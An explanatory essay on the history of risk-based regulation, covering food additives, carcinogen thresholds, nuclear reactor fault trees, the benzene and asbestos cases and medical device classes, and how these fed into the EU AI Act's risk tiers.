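# Where risk-based technology regulation came from and how it spread to AI

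## What does it mean to regulate a technology by risk?

Risk-based regulation applies stricter rules, or closer attention from the regulator, to products and activities where harm is more likely or more severe. Governments use this approach for chemicals, nuclear power, medical devices, food and personal data. In 2024 the European Union extended it to artificial intelligence with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a general law that sorts AI systems into four risk tiers.

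Regulating a technology by risk means taking more care where more can go wrong. The principle is hard to object to, but applying it requires somebody to work out what can go wrong, how often and how badly, and somebody to decide how much of it people should put up with. Engineers, economists and lawyers have all developed vocabularies for these jobs, and they do not always mean the same thing by the same word.

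### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Bleach is just as corrosive in a locked cupboard as on the floor beside a toddler, but locking it away reduces the risk by making harm less likely. The European Union's General Food Law of 2002 makes this distinction. It defines a hazard as an agent in food, or a condition of food, that could damage health, and risk as a function of the probability and severity of that damage. The AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way but does not limit it to health.

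In its simplest form, risk is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose one in every 100 owners of a vegetable slicer cuts a finger on it each year, and each cut costs €200 in treatment and lost work. The risk is 0.01 × €200, or €2 per owner per year. A heater that sets fire to one home in 100,000 each year, at a cost of €200,000 per fire, has a risk of 0.00001 × €200,000, which is also €2. Among a million owners, the slicer would cause 10,000 cut fingers and the heater ten burnt homes, each totalling €2 million a year. Most people would still treat the two differently, because a fire can kill and can harm neighbours who never chose the heater. The calculation also depends on somebody's decision about what a burnt home is worth in euros. Legal definitions leave room for such considerations by describing risk as a "combination" or "function" of probability and severity, without requiring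 anyone to multiply them.

Calling something a risk affects how people handle it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski points out that people try to avoid a danger but accept a risk for the sake of some benefit, and that they usually measure risk across a whole population. Ten burnt homes in a million may seem acceptable in exchange for cheap heating, though the ten families who lived in them would see it differently.

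The calculations above depend on records of cut fingers and burnt homes. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, using "risk" only for cases where people can know the odds. Anyone can calculate the odds for a perfect die. That isn't possible for a fire in a particular house, but an insurer with records of many houses can count how many burn in a year. Similarly, a roughly constant share of champagne bottles bursts, so champagne makers add the loss to their costs as they would wages.

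Knight then considered a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. A table of past cases is little help here because no other case is similar enough. Knight called this uncertainty. The manufacturer will probably still put a figure on the chance of success, and Knight did not deny that people act on such figures. He objected that the figure looks like a probability but is not based on a group of similar cases. He acknowledged that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique. In a later chapter, he also briefly mentioned events so unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement.

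Writers on regulation now tend to use "uncertainty" for any state in which the probabilities, or even the possible harms, are unknown. A regulator in that position cannot do the slicer-and-heater calculation. It can wait for data, act without them, or leave the matter out of the calculation. Kaminski, drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Farber, cites an example of the third response, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk.

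### From an estimate to a decision

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the classic account of how officials go from identifying a hazard to regulating it. A committee of the US National Research Council wrote it at the direction of Congress after bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee separated risk assessment, which means estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about an assessed risk and doing it.

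When a factory uses a solvent, the assessors first find out whether it causes a harm such as cancer (hazard identification). They work out how the chance of cancer rises with the amount a person takes in (dose-response assessment) and how much the workers actually breathe (exposure assessment). They then combine these findings to describe the danger to those workers, including how uncertain the assessors are about it (risk characterisation). The managers consider that description along with what ventilation would cost, what the engineers can do and what the public will accept, and then choose a rule.

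Assessment is less purely scientific than this division suggests, as the National Research Council committee knew. Data on human beings are scarce, so assessors have to choose how to infer what they need from what they have, for instance how to estimate the effects of low doses from the effects of high ones. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". In Kaminski's example from food safety, regulators who were unsure how to apply the results of animal experiments to people settled on a factor of 100, a round number based more on judgement than on any finding. The scheme also assumes that there is a dose, so anyone assessing a program that ranks job applicants, which has none, must invent a substitute.

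Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a regulator or firm decides to tolerate, and no assessment can determine it. In 1958 the US Congress in effect set this level at zero for cancer from food additives. The Delaney Clause banned any additive that research had shown might cause cancer. For hormones in beef, the US Food and Drug Administration instead sets a tolerance, which is the amount it allows.

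### Bans, rules, licences, rights and lawsuits

Lawmakers dealt with dangerous things long before anyone calculated the probability of harm, and most of their methods are still in use. The bluntest is the ban. A town council can forbid private fireworks without knowing how dangerous any particular rocket is. Another method is precaution, in which officials restrict an activity before anyone has proved or measured its harm. For example, they may close a beach over a cloudy water sample and reopen it once the laboratory reports. Under the European Union's food law, authorities may take provisional measures when an assessment finds a possible harm but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

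Fixed technical rules apply to everyone alike. Every new car must have seat belts, even if its owner will rarely drive it. Licensing forbids an activity until the applicant has shown that it should be allowed, which is why a learner may not drive alone before passing the test. An individual right holds whatever the odds, so a patient may refuse an operation that is almost certain to help. Liability applies after harm has occurred, as when a café owner pays a customer who slipped on a wet floor and sued.

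Scholars disagree about how far risk regulation differs from bans and licences. Kaminski groups all three together, along with measures that apply after a product goes on sale, such as monitoring and recalls. Many scholars use the term only for laws under which officials measure and reduce harms and accept that some will remain, often after a cost-benefit analysis. They contrast this approach with precaution, and usually associate the first with the United States and the second with Europe. That division is doubtful, since American regulators are strongly precautionary about new medicines and nuclear reactors, which they keep out of use until they judge them safe enough. The narrower definition still helps to distinguish the methods. Officials who regulate by risk in this sense generally assume that people will use the technology and look for ways to make its use tolerable, while someone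 proposing a ban has asked whether people should use it at all.

Risk regulation contrasts more sharply with a rights-based approach. *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020) describes a rights-based approach as one that starts from existing obligations on human rights, the rule of law and democracy, and makes them the main subject of discussion. Risk regulation, as the paper describes it, starts from costs and benefits, sometimes with precaution added. The two approaches can give opposite answers. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a small group of applicants but saves everybody else a good deal of time, its benefits may outweigh its costs, but an applicant with a right to contest the decision can do so regardless.

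Many legal scholars think lawsuits alone are a poor way to govern AI, including Kaminski, who gives several reasons. A claimant has to show what caused the harm, which is difficult because AI systems are hard to see into. The programmers may have been unable to foresee what the system did. Litigation that needs technical experts is expensive. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, are large in total but too small for any one person to be worth suing over. Rules that apply before harm occurs avoid many of these problems, but injured people usually receive nothing under them, and regulators lose the court cases that might show them where the rules are failing. A country can have both systems, though one sometimes displaces the other. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices overrode claims for damages under state law.

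### Four things with one name

Suppose a large company ranks job applicants with software, and a government decides to regulate such software "by risk". Kaminski identifies at least four models the government might have in mind.

One approach is the quantitative assessment that developed in US administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s. Under it, a government agency would have to measure how many good candidates the software turns away, put a value on that, and weigh it against the cost of a rule. An agency that cannot measure a harm will struggle to regulate it.

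A government that modelled its rules on US environmental law would place the burden on the company. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, those responsible for a project must study its likely effects beforehand and publish the study, called an environmental impact statement, so that the public can debate it. The company would have to publish a similar study before switching the software on, and would then hear from unions, journalists and disappointed applicants. It would not have to choose the less harmful option. Critics of environmental impact statements complain that they require disclosure but no substantive action.

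The British version is about how regulators spend their own time. It goes back to the Hampton Report of 2005, where Philip Hampton urged UK regulators to concentrate their resources where the need was greatest. Officials decide how much risk they will tolerate, score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk, and send inspectors accordingly. A company might notice only how often inspectors come, if they come at all.

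In enterprise risk management, the last of the four, a firm manages its own risks. Managers list what could go wrong, reduce those risks, and repeat the process for as long as the software is in use, largely to avoid lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A government may only publish advice, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does. How well the approach works then depends heavily on the firm's culture, including whether employees feel able to challenge their managers.

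Kaminski does not offer this as a complete list, and it has a gap when applied to AI. She counts the draft AI Act as a clear descendant of the British model, while noting that its drafters also borrowed from product law. But choosing which firms to inspect differs from choosing which firms owe which duties. In the AI Act, a system's risk tier, the legal category with its own set of duties, mainly determines what the system's maker and user must do, whether or not they are ever inspected. That is closer to how lawmakers treat medical devices than to anything in the Hampton Report.

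Using one name for all of this causes problems, which are easiest to see with impact assessments. An impact assessment is a written study of the harm a project or system may do, prepared beforehand by those responsible for it. People who call for one in debates about AI often have in mind the environmental kind, which is published and open to public comment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company must prepare one before high-risk uses of personal data but need not publish it. Corporate risk managers regard the same document as an internal working paper.

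These purposes conflict. Managers may write less candid assessments if they know the public will read them, and nobody can hold a public consultation on every software update. The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, sought a compromise in which companies would keep their full reports private and the Federal Trade Commission would publish an annual report and a database of selected material. Kaminski traces recurring complaints about AI rules to critics wanting public oversight from rules that were drafted for internal management.

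### Models, systems and the frontier

In AI, "model" has a narrower meaning than in Kaminski's list. An AI model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes during training until the function does well on examples. An AI system is the working product, which includes the model, the software that feeds it data and shows or acts on the output, and sometimes hardware such as a camera or a robot arm. The European Commission's expert group on AI, in a 2019 definition that Petit and De Cooman quote, described AI systems as software, possibly with hardware, that people design to take in data about its surroundings and choose the best action towards a given goal. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the GPT models trained by the American company OpenAI.

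The harm a technology can do usually depends on the system it is built into and the setting where that system is used. Developers could put the same image-recognition model into an app that sorts holiday photographs and a machine that looks for tumours. A mistake in the app would matter little, but a mistake in the machine could kill a patient. Lawmakers therefore often judge risk by a product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it made the product for.

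A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing computer code and answering medical questions. Developers can build it into many products, and the firm that trained it may never hear of most of them. A regulator therefore has no single intended purpose from which to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group changes whenever a company releases a better one. Knight's insurer could estimate risk from his tables of burnt houses, but regulators of frontier models have little comparable data. Each generation can do things that earlier ones could not, and whatever accident records exist come mostly from the earlier ones.

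## How did chemical and nuclear safety rules come to rest on acceptable risk?

Quantitative risk regulation developed in the American agencies responsible for food, factory air and nuclear reactors. In the 1950s, their officials mostly asked whether a thing was safe. By the 1980s, they were estimating its risk and comparing the estimate with a figure set in advance, so "safe" had come to mean that a thing carried some risk, but less than that figure. The legal scholar William Boyd dates most of this change to between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s (Boyd (2012), *Genealogies of Risk*). Pressure for the change had been building since 1958.

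### Why zero stopped working

Richard Merrill, who was chief lawyer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, thinks supporters of the Delaney Clause expected it to affect very few products. His *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) recounts that a National Cancer Institute scientist published a list of suspected carcinogens the year before Congress passed the clause, and it contained only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant.

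Better chemical tests upset that expectation. Until about 1955, a laboratory that found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide in food usually reported zero, in good faith. New techniques then made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. When FDA researchers analysed 120 foods in the early 1980s, they found residues of sixty chemicals, thirty-nine of them at levels that chemists in 1955 would have missed. Because the legal definition of "food additive" includes substances that reach food indirectly, for instance from packaging, each improvement in testing could add to the list of things the FDA might have to ban, even if the food itself had not changed.

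Meanwhile, toxicologists were finding more carcinogens. The biochemist Bruce Ames pointed out that the National Cancer Institute had judged 60 per cent of about 200 tested chemicals carcinogenic, though he acknowledged that it had tested suspicious chemicals first and given rodents the highest dose they could tolerate. Many carcinogens turned out to be natural, including some in peanut mould and some that form on broiled meat. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed about a third of cancers to diet and no more than 1 per cent to chemical additives. A law that banned traces of a dye but did not address carcinogens formed by grilling began to look odd.

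FDA officials read the clause narrowly. They decided, for example, that industrial pollutants called PCBs were not "food additives", because PCBs do nothing useful in food. Otherwise, every contaminated fish would have been illegal. By Merrill's count, the agency relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. In March 1977 it did follow the law's logic with a popular product, announcing that it must ban the sweetener saccharin because a Canadian study had found that saccharin caused cancer in rats. Merrill (1978), in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, describes public incredulity and demands in Congress for a new law. Congress soon passed one to keep saccharin on sale.

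### One in 100 million, then one in a million

Farmers fattened cattle with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA a way out by amending the Delaney clause so that the agency could approve such a drug if an approved test found "no residue" of it in the meat. Approval then depended on how sensitive the test was, because a perfect test would find some residue in nearly every steak, including those a crude test would pass.

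The FDA drew on work by Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute to set the standard. Their work followed a scare just before Thanksgiving in 1959, when officials found a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries and the health department asked the institute what level would be safe. Mantel and Bryan replaced "safe" with "virtually safe", which their 1961 paper, *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, defined as a risk of one in 100 million.

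Mantel and Bryan's method derives a permitted dose from an animal experiment. Suppose that none of 100 rats develops a tumour at the test dose. The true risk may still be above zero, but the experimenters can be 99 per cent confident that it is below 4.5 per cent. Mantel and Bryan start from that upper limit. They then assume that risk falls along the tail of a bell curve, by one standard deviation for each tenfold cut in dose, which they believed was slower than the fall for real chemicals. On that curve, reducing the risk from 4.5 per cent to one in 100 million means dividing the dose by about 8,000. If none of 1,000 rats had developed a tumour, the starting figure would have been 0.46 per cent and the divisor about 1,000. A company that paid for a bigger experiment could therefore leave more of its drug in the meat. According to the historian Linda Nash (2016, in *From Safety to Risk*),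 the FDA's first proposal to use the method was meant only to encourage better testing.

In that proposal, the DES "sensitivity of the method" rule of 1973, the FDA kept the target of one in 100 million, while conceding that the level was arbitrary and that no experiment could prove absolute safety. It later loosened the target to one in a million. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks 2019), a memoir by a toxicologist who worked at the agency, credits the change to the FDA's chief counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, who settled on the new figure after long discussions. On Mantel and Bryan's curve, loosening the target a hundredfold raises the allowed dose only about sevenfold.

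One in a million means one extra case of cancer for every million people exposed throughout their lives. Roughly 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, so this exposure would raise a person's chance from 40 per cent to 40.0001 per cent. Its use as a threshold spread from beef to waste dumps and water supplies, and Shrader-Frechette (2024) still describes it as the standard level for a negligible risk. The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly looked for a justification and found none. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) reports that somebody at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions", and that Mantel said he and Bryan had pulled their figure out of a hat. That is embarrassing if officials present the number as a scientific finding, but as a policy it is no more arbitrary than a speed limit, which can also be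 too high or too low.

The one-in-a-million threshold was hard to reconcile with the wording of the statute. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it put the risk to people at no more than one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals a year later. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, but found that Congress could have meant to ban even trivial risks. The FDA had a similar problem with the "no residue" rule. From 1987 it treated meat as having no residue if the residue its chemists could detect posed a risk below one in a million. Justice Department lawyers advised in 1995 that a detected residue cannot be "no residue", and the agency dropped the definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002). Current federal regulations still use one in a million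 to set how sensitive the residue test must be. The Delaney Clause also remains in force, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the food dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats by a mechanism that the agency said does not operate in people.

### Counting the extra cancers

An assessor today would usually draw a straight line where Mantel and Bryan drew a curve. Suppose that rats take in 50 milligrams of a solvent per kilogram of body weight every day, and that this gives a quarter of them tumours they would not otherwise have had. Dividing 0.25 by 50 gives a potency of 0.005, the added lifetime risk for each daily milligram per kilogram. (Real assessments also adjust for the difference in size between rats and people.)

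The same solvent is in a city's tap water at 0.035 milligrams per litre. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 0.07 milligrams a day, or 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Multiplying the solvent's potency, 0.005, by this dose gives a lifetime cancer risk of 0.000005, or five in a million. If two million people drink the water all their lives, we would expect ten extra cancers, about one every seven years. A regulator who accepts a risk of one in a million would tolerate two extra cancers, and would order the water company to cut the concentration to a fifth of its present level.

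That estimate depends mostly on assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. The rats swallowed 50,000 times the human dose, and nobody has observed the effects of doses in between. If risk instead fell with the square of the dose, the same rat data would give an estimate of 0.0002 extra cancers in the whole city. Mantel and Bryan's curve, drawn through the same point, gives about 0.08. If the solvent causes no cancer below some threshold, and the human dose is under it, the estimate is zero. Testing more rats would do little to show which assumption is right, because a laboratory would need millions of them to detect a risk of a few in a million.

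Regulators chose the linear no-threshold model because it was cautious. The International Commission on Radiological Protection adopted it in the late 1950s, after doctors had found more leukaemia among radiologists, and called it the most conservative assumption. *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science* (Murakami, 2016) therefore treats it as a tool for protecting people that was never meant to predict how many would fall ill. But multiplying the model's risk estimate by a population gives a number that looks like a prediction, and both industry and its critics have argued over it as one.

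### Trees of failure

Chemical regulators had data from animal tests, while nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of an accident that had not happened. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a worst case for a large reactor, with 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, but nobody could reliably estimate its probability. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the first serious attempt in the Reactor Safety Study, completed in October 1975.

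Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with a mishap and works forwards. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the building around the reactor leaks one time in ten. The chance of all three is one in a million per year. The figure for the pumps comes from a fault tree, which begins with the failure and works backwards to its causes, such as a burnt-out motor, a closed valve or a power cut. If any single cause is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities, which is roughly right when they are small. If several causes must coincide, the engineer multiplies them. Ordinary valves and motors have service records, so the method can estimate the odds of a disaster nobody has seen from the rates of small, common failures. It also needs a full list of parts and the ways they fail, which nobody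 has for an AI model. Missile engineers had developed fault trees in the early 1960s, and *Risk in Historical Perspective* lists aerospace and defence among the fields where quantitative risk assessment began.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and found that most meltdowns would kill few people. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. The study estimated that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

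In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the study's error bounds were greatly understated, though it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The data were thin in places, and nobody knew how to quantify what operators would do in an emergency. Failures with a common cause were also hard to estimate. If each of two pumps fails one time in 100 and they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If one flood can disable both, the figure may be close to one in 100. Rasmussen's team often took a middle value, in this example one in 1,000, which critics called arbitrary. A common-cause failure had occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a worker checking for draughts with a candle started a fire that burned through the cables of several safety systems.

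The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident embarrassed the industry but improved the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break on which regulators had concentrated, and at Three Mile Island a valve had stuck open and the operators had misread the signs. Nuclear regulators have continued to use event and fault trees, which are better at finding a plant's weak points than at producing a trustworthy estimate of its total risk. A full assessment that traces the radiation to people living nearby could also take more than 100 person-years, according to Literary Hub's *The Misleading Neoliberal Promise of the Risk Expert*.

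### The benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers, wanted to avoid this sort of arithmetic. It had completed four health rules in six years, and congressional auditors calculated that at that pace it would need more than a century to deal with the hazards already known. So in 1977 it proposed a general policy for carcinogens. Good evidence that a substance caused cancer in people or animals would be enough for OSHA to set an emergency limit, then a permanent one at the lowest level employers could feasibly reach. *With Regard for Persons* (Boyd, 2023) describes how trade associations formed the American Industrial Health Council to fight the policy, and how the council put the capital cost at up to $88 billion.

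Benzene became the test case. About 600,000 workers breathed it in refineries, rubber plants and other workplaces, and industry hardly disputed that it causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted level from ten parts per million to one without estimating how many lives the cut would save. It reasoned that nobody could identify a safe level, so the limit should be as low as the industry could manage.

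The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for only some of the majority, held that OSHA had to show a "significant risk" at existing levels before it could regulate. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens added that the test was "not a mathematical straitjacket", but agencies still concluded that they should calculate risks. OSHA adopted one in a thousand over a working life as its threshold for significant risk, a thousand times the lifetime risk that the FDA was prepared to ignore in beef.

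Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on the worker. He was partly right. OSHA spent most of a decade on studies and risk assessments before it reissued the limit of one part per million in 1987, this time without opposition from any major party. By one estimate, based on OSHA's own figures, the delay caused 275 deaths from leukaemia and another blood cancer. Other estimates range from a few dozen to more than 1,000. Boyd blames the delay on the ruling and the habits it encouraged. But in the same years OSHA's head under President Ronald Reagan was withdrawing dozens of rules and cutting inspections, so a different ruling probably would not have produced the limit promptly.

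### The Red Book

The National Research Council's 1983 report, known as the Red Book for its cover, gave agencies a procedure that separated assessing a risk from managing it. Boyd shows that the American Industrial Health Council had campaigned for this separation and had asked for an independent board of scientists to carry out all federal cancer assessments. The Council's staff also drafted the language Congress used to fund the study. The separation appealed to industry because, if the harm a chemical does is a purely scientific question, someone can always ask for more science before the government acts.

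The committee accepted only part of what the council wanted. It recommended that agencies keep the two jobs distinct and follow common written guidelines, but it advised against handing assessment to a separate body. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the only federal regulator to follow the recommendation on guidelines. Its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had returned in 1983 to an agency in disgrace. He compared risk data to a captured spy, saying "if you torture it long enough, it will tell you anything", but he hoped that open, orderly calculation would win back public trust.

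### Three explanations

Historians attribute agencies' turn to risk to more than better science. Boyd argues that the main cause was political. During the inflation of the 1970s, the White House and business groups wanted to restrain health and safety agencies, and requiring them to quantify every harm before acting was an effective way to do it. Boyd also gives science a part, because better detection revealed far more contamination than either a ban or a calculation could easily handle.

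Nash traces the change further back, to Cold War defence planning. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had developed formal ways of comparing options under uncertainty, and a new generation of agency managers learned these methods through universities and policy schools. Environmental rules that had rested on biology and on assumptions about human rights came to rest on economics. This account fits nuclear regulation well, because the fault trees came from missile work and James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission when it ordered the Reactor Safety Study, had come from RAND. It fits the FDA less well, because the one-in-a-million figure grew out of work by cancer researchers, a scare over cranberries and a lawyer's efforts to deal with an awkward statute.

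The French historians Soraya Boudia and Nathalie Jas doubt that there was ever such a clean break. In *Risk and "Risk Society" in Historical Perspective* (2007), they trace expert management of industrial dangers back to the nineteenth century. In *The Greatness and Misery of Science in a Toxic World*, they argue that rules on poisons mostly came out of compromises that industry could accept, even where the law was strict on paper. For example, the FDA tried to keep DES off the market in the 1940s under a precautionary law, then reversed itself under industry lobbying. This is a useful corrective to Boyd because it suggests that agencies could fail to protect people well before anyone required them to calculate risk, though it does not undermine his point about burdens of proof.

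### What the method cost

Calculating a chemical's risk can take decades. The EPA began to reassess dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in the 1980s, and by 2023 it had not published a final estimate of the cancer risk. The estimates it had considered differed by a factor of about 1,000. The National Research Council itself warned in 2009 that the risk assessment process was "bogged down". Assessors also evaluate chemicals one at a time, but people are exposed to mixtures, which are hard to test. Callahan and Sexton calculate that testing every combination of three chemicals at five doses each takes 125 groups of animals, or 750 animals at six to a group.

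The heaviest court defeat was over asbestos, which scars the lungs and causes cancer. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all products containing it, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but the act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure. They read this to mean that it had to work out the costs and benefits of each milder option before it could choose a ban. They also thought the cost per life saved was absurdly high for some products, and remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings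 would save.

After failing to ban asbestos with a decade of evidence, the EPA had little reason to try to ban anything else, and it hardly used the power for a quarter of a century. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies were still importing. The earlier defeat owed as much to the wording of the act as to risk assessment, since a law can require an agency to measure a risk without requiring it to calculate the cost of every alternative.

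### Starting from the hazard

Boyd would return to something like OSHA's cancer policy, under which officials protect people once there is evidence of a hazard and revise the protections as they learn more. European Union chemicals law already works partly this way. Under the 2006 REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year cannot sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. Until 2016, the US EPA generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to test it.

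The European Chemicals Agency can list a substance as a serious concern based on its properties alone, without estimating how many people it will harm. For example, the substance may cause cancer, or persist in the environment and build up in living bodies. The European Commission can then move it to a second list, after which companies need permission to use it past a set date. Risk is considered at this stage, but the company has to make the case. It must show that it controls the risk adequately or, where there is no known safe level, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Other parts of REACH are closer to the American model, in that officials normally have to show an unacceptable risk before restricting a substance. However, there is a shortcut for carcinogens in consumer goods, which the Commission used in 2018 to limit 33 substances in clothing and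 shoes.

A hazard trigger has the same weakness as the Delaney Clause, since it can treat a solvent that never leaves a sealed machine the same as one that workers breathe all day. The permission stage exists partly to separate such cases, but it creates work for everyone involved. REACH has also been slow. Nearly two decades after it came into force, its list of substances of serious concern held about 250 entries, out of more than 20,000 registered substances.

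## Where did the practice of sorting products into risk classes come from?

Regulators of chemicals assessed products one at a time, but regulators of medical devices had too many to do the same. An American inventory from the early 1970s listed about 8,000 devices from about 1,000 manufacturers, according to *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025). Lawmakers therefore sorted types of device into a few classes and set different duties for each class. The AI Act's tiers descend from this practice, which belongs to product safety law. That law sets out what a manufacturer must do before and after selling a product, and seldom involves calculating how likely anyone is to be harmed.

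### Three classes

Before 1976, the FDA could act against most devices only after they had gone on sale, and only if the maker had contaminated them or labelled them falsely. Officials who wanted to check a product beforehand sometimes declared it a drug. They did this with contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy tests, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body.

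In 1970 a government study group under Theodore Cooper, who directed the National Heart and Lung Institute, proposed a separate system for medical devices. The group had reports of 512 deaths from heart valves and 89 from pacemakers, and it recommended three classes, with controls to match the risks and benefits of each. Congress had not yet passed a law when the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that doctors inserted into the womb, became a scandal. It had gone on sale at the start of the decade without official review, and by 1975 there were reports of at least 16 deaths, as well as miscarriages and pelvic infections. Later trials suggested that some of the harm came from how doctors inserted the device, and most investigators came to see only a small increase in risk over similar contraceptives. By then Congress had passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, with three classes much as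 Cooper's group had proposed.

Class I is for devices that "general controls" can make reasonably safe. These controls apply to all three classes and require makers to register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products honestly. Class II is for devices that need more than general controls, and for which officials know enough to write a performance standard, such as a minimum strength for a material. Class III is for devices that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and for which nobody knows enough to write adequate controls. Their makers need premarket approval, and must send the FDA full reports on safety and effectiveness, including any studies in patients, to get it.

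A device's class therefore depends on both how dangerous it is and how well people understand its dangers. A fairly hazardous machine can be in Class II if engineers know how to keep it safe. Congress also decided that any new kind of device would start in Class III and stay there until the FDA moved it down, which is a form of precaution.

### Cleared for resembling something else

A new device could avoid Class III by resembling an older one. Section 510(k) of the amended food and drug act requires a maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. If the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already in Class I or II, known as the predicate, the new device joins the same class and can go on sale. A device that resembled a Class III product from before 1976 could also use this route until the FDA called for approval applications for that type, an arrangement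 Congress expected to be temporary.

The FDA did not have the staff to do much else. In 1987 it estimated that reviewing an application for premarket approval took more than 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) notification. It was receiving about 100 applications and more than 5,000 notifications a year, so 2 per cent of the submissions took about half of the reviewing time. Writing standards for Class II devices would have taken even more work. The FDA estimated that each standard would take 40 staff-years, and Class II contained about 1,100 types of device. At that rate, the device centre's entire staff of nearly 800 would have needed more than 50 years to write them all. They wrote none between 1976 and 1990. During those 14 years, the typical Class II device only had to meet the general controls, which by definition were not enough for it, and be similar to a device already on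 sale.

Officials came to read "substantially equivalent" generously. A maker could cite a device from 1981 whose own maker had cited one from 1978, whose maker had in turn cited one from before the law. In 1984 Congress's technology office recorded the nicknames "piggybacking" and "equivalence creep" for this practice. From 1976 to 1982 the FDA received 19,431 notifications and found only 333 of the devices, or 1.7 per cent, not equivalent. By 1987 more than 80 per cent of the newer Class III devices had reached the market through 510(k).

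A series of small differences between devices can add up to a large one, and sometimes a single small difference has serious effects. In 1978 the American company Shiley changed the angle of a weld in its heart valve from 60 to 70 degrees. The rate of fractures in one of the valve's struts rose from 0.6 to 3.9 per cent, and failures of Shiley's valves eventually killed about 800 people. Shiley sold the altered valve only outside the United States, so 510(k) was not the cause, but a reviewer comparing the two designs on paper could easily have thought them equivalent.

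The start of the chain is also a problem, because the FDA panels that classified the devices of 1976 looked at types of device and did not test whether particular products were safe. A new device can therefore be judged to be as safe as a predicate whose own safety nobody examined.

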